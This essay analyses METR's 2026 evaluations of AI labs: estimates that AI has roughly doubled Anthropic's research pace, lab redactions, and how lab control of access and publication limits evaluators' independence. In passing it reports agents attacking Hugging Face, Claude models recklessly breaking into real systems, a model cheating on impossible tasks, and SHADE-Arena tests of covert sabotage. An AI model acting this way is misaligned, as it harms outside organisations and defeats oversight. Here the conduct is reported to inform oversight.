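Ruling out compute doesn't show that AI was responsible, because a better training method can also speed up progress, even if humans do all the research. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI capability had sped up relative to the trend since 2023, and that this seemed to come from "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The scores of reasoning models jumped once and then rose roughly two to three times as fast as those of other models. Several curves fit the data well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

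Hiring more researchers can also speed up AI development. METR had headcount figures, and according to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the acceleration. To separate the effect of hiring from the effect of AI, METR needed evidence about what AI was doing for the people who used it.

### Why twelve times as productive does not mean twelve times as fast

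In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. A few months earlier, they had estimated half that for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because, according to Infobae, people had answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey in May, so it was consistent in discounting one here, even though the answers would have supported a more dramatic finding.

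A 12-fold gain in researchers' speed can produce a much smaller gain in the speed of a whole project. Suppose a project takes ten days, with five spent on researchers' work and five on waiting for a model to train. If AI makes the researchers 12 times as fast, their work takes less than half a day, but the training still takes five days. The project then takes about five and a half days, which makes it not quite twice as fast.

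People may also be using AI for work they would otherwise not have done. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so staff skipped some experiments, but they now test far more ideas. The extra experiments are useful, but researchers presumably used to skip the ideas that looked least promising, so ten times as many experiments won't produce ten times as many discoveries.

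Counting code avoids asking people how productive they feel, though it has problems of its own. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated what this implied for a researcher's total output, which had to have grown less than eightfold because coding is only part of the job. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old and applied several standard economic models. All of them gave a gain of more than twofold from coding agents alone.

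Kwa's assumption is a big one, because AI can easily write twenty lines where a person would have written ten. He presented the conclusion as his own opinion and said others at METR disagreed. Even if he was right about researchers' output, a lab whose researchers produce twice as much may still improve its models less than twice as fast.

METR considered staff interviews and surveys, which it described as consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, though challenging to interpret. They are also consistent with quite different figures, so they can support the benchmark estimate but not replace it.

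### How much of the increase came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%. It called this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the question. METR also thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the earlier pace was 1.0 and the present pace is 2.0, the increase is 1.0, and additional help from AI accounts for 0.8. Hiring, better methods and everything else account for the other 0.2, so without the additional help from AI, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

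This calculation adds the effects of the causes together. One could instead multiply them, since a faster researcher and a larger team each increase the effect of the other. The pace without AI would then be 2 to the power of 0.2, or about 1.15. For a total pace of around two, the two methods give similar results. The uncertainty about the total pace matters more. With addition, the pace without AI would be 1.06 if the total were 1.3, and 1.4 if it were 3.

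None of these numbers measures what would happen if Anthropic stopped using its AI tomorrow, because its staff already had some help from AI in the earlier period and have since organised their work around having much more.

Anthropic may not have crossed the policy threshold that 80,000 Hours describes, a doubling of its research pace because of AI, even though its total pace was about 2.0. If Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without the extra AI, then AI multiplied its pace by 2.0 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7, which is short of a doubling. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the total pace would have to be nearly 2.7 before AI alone had doubled it. That is well above METR's central estimate but within the range that would not have surprised METR.

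On this reading of the threshold, METR's central figures put Anthropic somewhat below it, but they are so uncertain that Anthropic could easily be above it. If the policy counts the whole acceleration, Anthropic is already roughly at the threshold. METR called a crossing "plausible" in its review of the August risk report, but it was judging Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and by October Anthropic had finished training more capable ones.

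Ajeya Cotra went further than her colleagues in thinking that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She may well be right, but the published numbers aren't precise enough to establish it, and the public hasn't seen enough of the evidence on how much AI contributed.

### What Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR said it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but not most of its best evidence for them.

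METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements that get better results from the same compute), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public version has no figures for how much particular stages of training have sped up, or for how much AI contributed to each. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

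The missing evidence on bottlenecks would have been especially useful. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, compute or data would significantly hold back progress in the next 12 months, and inferred a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But it said it wasn't confident in this assessment, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Without the missing evidence, readers can't see what changed METR's mind or how close it came to the opposite view.

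According to thezvi, a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, although he also says that estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit bottlenecks. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers spoke of "signs of life". Getting from there to an AI that builds its own successor may take a year or much longer, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that would best help an outsider judge how long.

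thezvi also takes METR to be implying that the public argument from AECI is only the case it was allowed to make, and that there is a stronger one behind it. That is possible, and it would explain why a team that had expected little acceleration ended up believing in a doubling. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Evidence can be the most informative available and still leave people who have seen all of it disagreeing.

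McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that information about what was driving the speed-up was commercially sensitive, and that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap" for others to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He believed Anthropic had made the right decision, though the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

McCandlish's argument about risk is reasonable as far as it goes. Someone who fears a dangerous acceleration has good reason not to publish instructions for achieving it, and a rival could use a figure for one stage of training to decide where to concentrate its efforts. But Anthropic would want to hide the same figures if it cared only about its commercial lead. McCandlish gave both reasons, and outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions the concern about risk would have justified by itself. According to Brinsa, METR recorded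 Anthropic's rationale without endorsing it.

METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Six weeks earlier, Cotra had argued in a personal capacity that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. In the assessment, her colleagues had to ask the public to trust that kind of judgement.

Readers disagree about how useful the published part is. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) lists the redactions and the wide range of estimates among the important limitations, but still considers the central finding significant. thezvi would have liked fewer redactions, but accepts them if there would have been no report without them. Responding to journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, he says he thinks legislators should want to see the full report. Giving them access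 would at least partly address McCandlish's worry about rivals, since a committee could examine the evidence without publishing it.

### Which result would have suited Anthropic

Anthropic's interests were mixed and did not clearly favor one answer, so people could not check METR's conclusion for bias by seeing whether it matched what Anthropic wanted.

Anthropic's planned sale of shares probably gives it a reason to want a high figure. NDTV reported on the assessment when the company was preparing to go public later that month, in what could be the largest initial public offering ever. Investors would presumably like to hear that a company is improving its product twice as fast as it did a year ago. Some might instead worry that governments would intervene to slow it down, so even this incentive isn't entirely clear.

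Amodei's call for a slower pace also gave Anthropic a reason to want a high figure. In September, while METR was partway through its work, he had named acceleration as his first reason for slowing down. If METR had reported that nothing unusual was happening at Anthropic, his critics would have had a strong argument against him.

The policy threshold, by contrast, gives Anthropic a reason to prefer a low estimate, because crossing it would commit the company to further safeguards. Anthropic had also told the public in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. A finding that AI was tripling it would have made that statement look badly wrong, or at least badly out of date.

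A cynic could therefore say that METR's result was about as convenient for Anthropic as possible. A doubling is fast enough to impress investors and support Amodei's argument, but humans remain in charge and whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold is still debatable. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

A convenient result can still be true, and some evidence suggests that METR wasn't trying to please Anthropic. METR had expected a lower figure. It told readers that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence, and it publicly doubted Anthropic's position on the threshold. If METR had wanted to please the company, it had easier options, such as repeating the 1.7 that Anthropic had already published and saying nothing about the threshold.

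A more realistic worry is that a preference could have affected the result without anyone intending it. The analyses that METR tried gave answers from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. When so many answers fit the data, the final judgement depends on what seems reasonable to the people making it. METR's team had spent eleven weeks discussing the question with Anthropic staff who had views of their own, and could easily have moved towards those views because the staff were well informed, persuasive, or both. METR controlled its own methods, so its independence in fact may have remained intact, but an outsider has little way of knowing.

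Agreement with Anthropic's other figures does little to support METR's estimate, because all the estimates use Anthropic's data. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an acceleration of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. The Haiku 5.5 card gave 1.7, and METR then arrived at 1.9. METR's figure is largely the Haiku estimate with newer models added, so if AECI exaggerates recent progress, it does so in both estimates.

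Anthropic's other measures of automation have the same limitation, because they are also the company's own account of its work. Anthropic tracks how much of its internal research Claude leads. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated these figures to predict that Claude would be leading that research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. His prediction fits METR's finding that fully autonomous work may soon play a larger role.

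The analysis that McCandlish promised for the weeks after METR's report could make clear what Anthropic thinks about its threshold. But anyone checking METR's estimate would need either the evidence that Anthropic redacted or a way to test the unreleased models directly.

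## How a lab's control of access creates dependence

Anyone who wants to repeat METR's measurement of Anthropic needs Anthropic's permission. The company decides who may examine its unreleased models, what they may look at, for how long, and whether they may come back. METR takes no payment for its assessments, so it has no fee to lose by writing a harsh report, but it could still lose the access it needs for most of its work.

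A lab's control of access poses what accountants call an intimidation threat to an evaluator's independence. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, researchers and evaluators were already worried in October 2026 that the leading labs could influence independent reviews by restricting publication and controlling access to sensitive information.

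### What the lab supplies

METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments from March 2023 to September 2026, and labels 19 of them as partnerships. The other three had no company involvement and were all about DeepSeek or Qwen models, which anyone can download. An evaluator can test a lab's unreleased models only if the lab gives it access.

A lab's influence starts with its choice of evaluator. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of evaluator access at Anthropic. Organisations on the lowest level, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the middle level get more information and can publish without permission. Only METR is on the top level, with access like an employee's. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, financial and operational independence, enough access, and freedom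 to publish. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic also decides who meets them, so an evaluator on the lowest level has a reason to please Anthropic, which could move it to a higher one.

A lab's terms can differ even between jobs for the same evaluator. When Jurkovic and colleagues published their review on 20 October, Anthropic had the right to veto it, although it had announced five days earlier that it could not veto the work of METR's embedded team. The review's terms predated the announcement, but an evaluator that has to negotiate each job separately needs to keep the lab's goodwill.

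The lab also agrees the scope and provides the models, the data and often the computing. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that they used about $400,000 of free computing in six days while investigating the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. OpenAI first let them process 40 million tokens (short pieces of text) per minute, then raised the limit to 180 million and finally to 400 million. At the original limit, the same work could have taken up to ten times as long. A lab could therefore hamper an investigation without refusing anything, by leaving such a limit unchanged.

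More donations would only partly reduce evaluators' dependence on labs, because even a well-funded evaluator would still need a lab's permission for some kinds of access. For example, the team's analysis repeatedly triggered OpenAI's filters for cybersecurity requests until OpenAI gave the team a version of the model without them.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between controlling the design of an evaluation and controlling the resources it runs on. It treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the evaluator can rely on it for the funded period, but treats a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. On this view, METR often controls the design of its work at Anthropic and OpenAI but not the resources.

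In a study of twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources never had more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because the study counts insecure resources against independence. It also doesn't show that these evaluators reached softer conclusions. For that, the study relies on Meredith Whittaker's earlier argument that researchers who depend on industry feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access.

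### When it pays to soften a report

An invented example shows how strong this pressure would have to be. Suppose an evaluator has found something seriously wrong at a lab, and publishing the finding is worth 10 units to the evaluator. Each future assessment at the same lab is worth 4, but the evaluator multiplies that value by 0.8 for each step into the future because later benefits are less certain. The next assessment is therefore worth 3.2 today, the one after it 2.56, and so on. All the future assessments together are worth 4 × 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 16.

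Suppose that publishing the finding raises by q the probability that the lab permanently excludes the evaluator. The evaluator gains 10 by publishing but loses 16q on average. It therefore does better by softening the report when 16q is greater than 10, or q is greater than 0.625.

The calculation doesn't include a fee. The same numbers could apply to an evaluator that cares only about safety, because it may believe that its future assessments would prevent more harm than this one report. That may make the temptation harder to resist, since giving in can feel like the responsible thing to do.

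With these numbers, the evaluator should publish a severe finding unless exclusion is quite likely. But if the lab dislikes one blunt sentence, and keeping that sentence is worth only 1, the evaluator does better to remove it once q exceeds 1/16, or about 6%. A blunt sentence would presumably annoy the lab less than a severe finding, so q would be lower too. Still, dependence would probably affect an evaluator's tone and emphasis long before it led anyone to hide evidence of a catastrophe.

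If the law guaranteed access, q would be zero and the evaluator would never gain by softening. Even a temporary guarantee could be enough. If the lab had to allow the next three assessments whatever the evaluator wrote, only the fourth and later ones would be at risk, and they are worth about 8.2 today. That is less than 10, so the evaluator should publish even if the lab is certain to shut it out afterwards. A guarantee of two assessments would not quite be enough, because the assessments still at risk would be worth 10.24.

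A reputational penalty also helps deter softening. If the expected loss from the penalty is 3, softening is worthwhile only when 16q is greater than 13, so q has to be above 0.81. If the expected loss is 6, softening is never worthwhile. The expected loss depends on the chance of discovery, so the deterrent weakens as outsiders see less of the evidence. If they would discover one softened report in ten, the damage on discovery would have to be 60 to produce an expected loss of 6.

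Nobody knows the real value of q, but it seems to have been low for METR's criticisms so far. After METR criticized Anthropic's staff survey in May 2026, the company gave it more access. In November, METR wrote that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR had just received the best access Anthropic gives to any evaluator, so it had more to lose than ever before.

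A lab also has its own reasons not to retaliate. Anthropic benefits from METR's reports only if people believe them, and people would believe them less if Anthropic ended METR's access after a critical one. This protects METR best against retaliation that everyone would notice. A lab can retaliate less visibly by letting an agreement lapse, sharing less data next time, or giving the next review to another evaluator. No METR review has yet concluded that Anthropic's models posed a high risk of catastrophe, so METR's experience doesn't show how Anthropic would respond to one that did.

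### Choosing among honest evaluators

A lab can get a flattering report even if no evaluator softens its findings. In another invented example, a lab asks three unbiased evaluators to estimate the same risk. Their errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero, with the same standard deviation. The lab reads the three drafts and allows only the most favourable one to be published.

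On average, that draft will be about 0.85 standard deviations more favourable to the lab than the truth. If the true acceleration of research were 2.0, the standard deviation were 0.3, and the lab wanted a low figure, the published estimate would average about 1.75. Anyone who examined the published report would find that the evaluator was honest and its methods were sound.

Hiring more evaluators increases this bias, from an expected 0.56 standard deviations or so with two evaluators to 1.16 with five. If the lab had to publish every report, more evaluators would help. The average of three estimates would have no bias, and its typical error would be about 40% smaller than that of a single estimate.

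Collecting rival drafts would be expensive and hard to keep secret. A lab could more easily choose one evaluator in advance, based on its past work. The lab could then exploit an evaluator's lasting tendency to judge favourably, but not chance errors in a report that hasn't been written yet. If lasting tendencies accounted for half the variance in the errors, and the lab knew them exactly, the bias would fall from 0.85 to about 0.6 standard deviations.

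Even when access is guaranteed, the lab may have picked a lenient evaluator before the guarantee began. To address this, someone other than the lab would have to choose the evaluator, or evaluators would have to announce every assessment at the start and publish every result. Anthropic allowed the first of these for METR's May review.

### Four labs in one report

On 19 May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which reduced its dependence on any single lab. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies used them. METR could also read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement, states that METR wrote a private report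 for each company. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public report, but they "had no editorial control".

Working with four companies at once gives an evaluator like METR some protection. If one company disliked the report and refused to take part again, METR would still have the other three, and the company's absence would be noticeable. METR also thinks that repeated assessments of a whole company are a more promising way to address risks from misaligned AI than assessing each model when it goes on sale. Regular assessments would also make it harder for a lab to choose a flattering moment to be assessed.

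However, the terms also let companies leave without public notice, which weakens this protection. Readers may therefore see results only for companies that were content to stay. The report covers four companies, but readers cannot tell from it whether a fifth began the process and left.

Even without editorial control, a company can choose what information to volunteer. METR relied partly on companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, and on incidents that companies reported to it privately. It balanced these with evidence the labs did not control, including its own tests, public information, and a survey of 349 technical workers.

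METR has since tried to gain more influence over which questions labs let it ask. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes what the public needs to know about AI development inside the labs and proposes how developers could work with METR to provide the evidence. A lab can ignore these recommendations, but because they are public, people can see which questions it left out.

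### Access to investigate two sets of incidents

METR had published a similar list of what outsiders should investigate when AI agents misbehave on 28 July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. A more thorough investigation would remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed.

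The next day, METR and OpenAI agreed on an investigation with much narrower terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions on METR's list. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the agents' cybersecurity benchmark had contributed to their misbehaviour. A yes would shift some of the blame from the models to the benchmark, but the question was fair because many of the agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

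The agreement excluded other questions at least as important. Wijk and colleagues could not investigate whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat were also out of scope. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information from the report, but it didn't need that right to keep these topics out, because the team had already agreed not to investigate them.

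The team also could not run the main model behind the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant the team couldn't change a detail of the situation and see whether the model still attacked.

The evaluators had to request data from OpenAI rather than retrieve it themselves. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the team pointed out gaps in the evidence, OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the last visit it provided a broader set of 1,196 transcripts. The work took six days instead of the planned two. Here criticism led to more access, whereas an intimidated evaluator would fear that it would lead to less. But the team had no right to the four extra days, and without them it would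 have published a much weaker report.

Wijk and colleagues still had far too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI, the company under investigation, provided the model for free, and so supplied both the evidence and the main tool for reading it. Some of the agents on the message board that the attackers used had also been running GPT-5.6 Sol. The team found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They noticed no cases of it lying, but could not rule out that it had deceived them.

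A footnote in the same report gives the most direct evidence of how dependence affects METR. The footnote explains that METR's work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". The team knew that their conduct might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. This affected their judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stood by their substantive conclusions.

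This is close to what one would expect from the invented example, with the pressure affecting presentation before conclusions. The team was open about this, but readers don't know which passages would otherwise have been blunter. The team also worried about other evaluators' access, not just METR's. Even if OpenAI had guaranteed METR access for ten years, a harsh report could have made Google or Meta less willing to admit anyone. A guarantee from one lab can't remove that worry, though a legal duty on all labs to admit evaluators could.

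METR got better terms for its investigation of the incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic agreed to let METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed its own employees to share confidential information.

| | OpenAI's Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Initial time | Two days on site | Eight weeks |
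| Extension | Four more days, at OpenAI's invitation | By mutual agreement |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, nearly all from the week of the attack | Wide access, including outside the period of the incidents |
| Staff | METR spoke in depth with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |

The wider access could be important because a lab's first explanation of an incident may be wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July. Anthropic described them at the time as closer to operational failures, since Claude appeared to have attacked real targets believing they were part of a simulation. After further analysis, Anthropic decided it had relied too much on Claude's own account of its beliefs. It now thought that Claude had acted recklessly and had been biased towards concluding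 that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. If METR had agreed in July to a short list of questions based on the first explanation, the list might not have covered Claude's bias or recklessness.

Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but any extension beyond eight weeks needs Anthropic's agreement.

### Employees who talk to evaluators

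Evaluators also need the lab's own employees to explain the data and point out what is missing. On 8 October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all worked on safety, published a letter about their dismissal from OpenAI the week before. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

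Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but had given no details. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was that he had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

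Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI rejected these accounts. It said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The letter urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

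The public can't tell from this who is right. A lab is entitled to dismiss people who mishandle its secrets, and it may have legal reasons not to describe what they did. But the dismissals could make evaluators' work harder even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Employees who have read Korbak's post may give the next evaluator shorter answers or avoid working with evaluators altogether, and the evaluator might never find out what they chose not to mention. Guaranteed access would not prevent this, because it could protect the evaluator from retaliation without protecting the employees it interviews.

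The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. thezvi considers those rules a key early test of the company's intentions. Anthropic has provided some such rules for METR's embedded team. Infobae reports that Anthropic's staff may share information freely with the team, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. A lab could still punish someone who had followed rules like these, but it would find it harder to claim that talking to the outside organisation was itself the offence.

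## Who decides what an evaluator may publish

Even when a lab's employees tell an evaluator everything they know, the public learns only what the evaluator may publish. Labs have offered evaluators very different publication terms, which affect what readers can conclude from a report and from the lack of one.

| Terms | What readers can infer from a published report | What readers can infer from silence |
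|---|---|---|
| Full confidentiality | Nothing, since there is no report | Nothing, not even whether anyone tested the model |
| Publication with a veto | What the evaluator found, in a case where the lab was willing to let people know | Possible bad news, but only if they knew a review was under way |
| Publication with redactions | What the evaluator concluded, though perhaps not why | The evaluator is late or chose not to publish |
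| Redactions the evaluator may describe and dispute | What the evaluator concluded, and how far it depends on hidden evidence | The evaluator is late or chose not to publish |
| Unrestricted publication | What the evaluator concluded, with all the evidence it thought worth including | The evaluator is late or chose not to publish |

Anthropic and OpenAI have between them used every arrangement except unrestricted publication. Evaluators can usually publish without restriction only when they need nothing from the lab, as when METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models that anyone can download.

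### Confidentiality agreements

Confidentiality agreements covered all of METR's early work with the labs, and some labs still use strict ones. Reuters saw a contract that bars an evaluator from including confidential information in a report without the lab's consent. If nearly everything the evaluator learns is confidential, the lab can decide whether the evaluator has anything worth publishing.

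METR also tries to stop outsiders from inferring confidential information from what it doesn't say. It sorts information into six levels of sensitivity, according to its February 2026 description of its confidentiality policy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff should not comment on labs based on non-public information. METR warns them not to confirm even that it lacks access to something, because listeners could work out by elimination what it does have access to.

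These precautions make sense for an organisation that holds the secrets of several competing labs. But they also mean that when METR staff praise a lab in public, or don't criticise it, readers can't assume that what METR knows privately is just as favourable.

### The veto over the May 2026 review

Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's May 2026 review of the company's claims about automated research. METR explains in an appendix to the updated version that the two organisations had a mutual nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic read the review before publication, mainly to redact sensitive information. METR could have disclosed any redactions, but Anthropic made none. METR attributed the veto right to the process still being a pilot, and wrote that it wanted future agreements to cover redactions only.

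Anthropic let METR call its evidence inadequate, though in a review that agreed that the risk was very low.

Anthropic had also let METR tell people that a review was under way, which made the veto harder to use. Suppose evaluators review 100 models and find serious problems in 20. Labs veto 15 of those 20 reports, and four of the 80 favourable reports never appear for innocent reasons. Readers who know about all 100 reviews will notice that 19 reports are missing. Because 15 of the 19 are about models with serious problems, readers should put the chance that a model with a missing report has a serious problem at 79%, up from 20% before they knew the report was missing.

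Now suppose readers don't know which models the evaluators reviewed, and another 900 models, with the same rate of serious problems, were never reviewed. Of the 919 models without a report, 195 have serious problems, or 21%. Readers can infer almost nothing from a missing report. The published reports would also lead them to underestimate how common serious problems are, since only five of the 81 describe any.

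If people know that a review took place, a lab with a mildly critical report has good reason to release it, because people might otherwise suspect something worse. The power to block publication is therefore most useful to a lab whose report is worse than anything people are likely to imagine. If the lab withholds it, people would know that something was probably wrong, but not whether the model was prone to deceiving its users or the lab had failed to monitor it.

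### How METR judges redactions

A right to redact is weaker than a veto, but it can still leave readers with a conclusion they can't check. How much this matters depends on what the lab removes. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed the redactions in an online comment. They covered details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought it was reasonable for OpenAI to review the report, because METR had not intended the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

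In March 2026, Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its sabotage risk report. METR, which had read the full version, assessed the redactions against four criteria in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It had used the same criteria in its pilot review the year before.

- Scope: what kind of material the lab removed, and how much. Anthropic marked each of the five cuts with a footnote.
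- Justification: whether the lab's public reason for a cut is right. Anthropic gave "intellectual property protection" for four of them. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive. Anthropic gave public safety as the reason for the fifth, and METR would have added operational security.
- Balance: whether the cuts strike a reasonable balance between the lab's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency. METR thought they did, because disclosure would have cost Anthropic something without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought Anthropic could have released some information from one passage at little cost.
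- Materiality: whether the hidden passages bear on any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report. METR wrote that the redacted information had little influence on its conclusions.

The last two criteria matter most for safety. A detail about training can be both real intellectual property and the best reason to think a model is dangerous, so a lab could give an honest reason for cutting it and still leave readers badly misinformed.

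METR's test, however, applies only to passages that a lab removes from a document, not to evidence that the lab leaves out from the start. A report without redactions may therefore contain less evidence than one with them. In March, METR did not assess whether information from its private correspondence with Anthropic should have been in the report. In May, METR had no specific redactions to comment on, but Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see in full. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to withhold this material.

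METR partly made up for this in March by labelling objections it had dropped because of something Anthropic told it privately. For example, METR had wanted Anthropic to check whether Opus 4.6 wrote about its decisions to cheat on impossible tasks. Anthropic replied that the model generally did, and METR withdrew the objection. Readers still had to trust Anthropic's answer, but they knew METR had asked and why it was satisfied.

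METR could also publish some private information that reflected badly on Anthropic. Anthropic told METR about methodological problems in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported, which was reassuring. But METR told readers that the mistake had made it slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

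Anthropic's publication review led METR to make one change to its own text. METR reworded a minor objection to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor in scale and training. Readers can see METR's view that the older model's good behaviour is not strong evidence about the newer one, but not the facts behind that view. METR said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information. Readers couldn't have noticed the change if METR hadn't disclosed it, because rewording leaves no visible gap.

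METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers four labs and summarises the redactions for all of them in a single statement. METR states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. It noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant to those conclusions, and it removed some interesting supporting details without saying where. METR also admits that it had "a relatively high bar" for which redactions it pushed back on, partly to protect its relationships with the companies. Readers cannot tell from this statement whether they would agree with METR that the missing information was unimportant.

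The four companies had no right to approve that report, but they received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR still left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. Any careful publisher would drop a claim it couldn't defend, but avoiding comparisons is harder to justify, because a regulator or a customer would want to know which lab had the weakest safeguards. An unrestricted right to publish wouldn't prevent this kind of restraint.

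### The October 2026 change

Amodei promised in September 2026 that embedded evaluators would be free of editorial control, and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals.

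Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

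Anthropic's reply does not necessarily contradict Reuters' account. The company may have wanted a veto over newcomers but not over METR, and it may have changed its position. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October, before Reuters published the story, so the article can't have caused the change. Amodei's public promise may have helped, since evaluators could point out that a veto would break it. More than 200 researchers had also signed a letter in September calling for evaluators to control their own findings.

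According to Reuters, METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and the limits of evaluators' access. Private interviews matter because employees may speak less freely in front of a colleague, and one measure discussed that month would have lab employees observe embedded teams at work.

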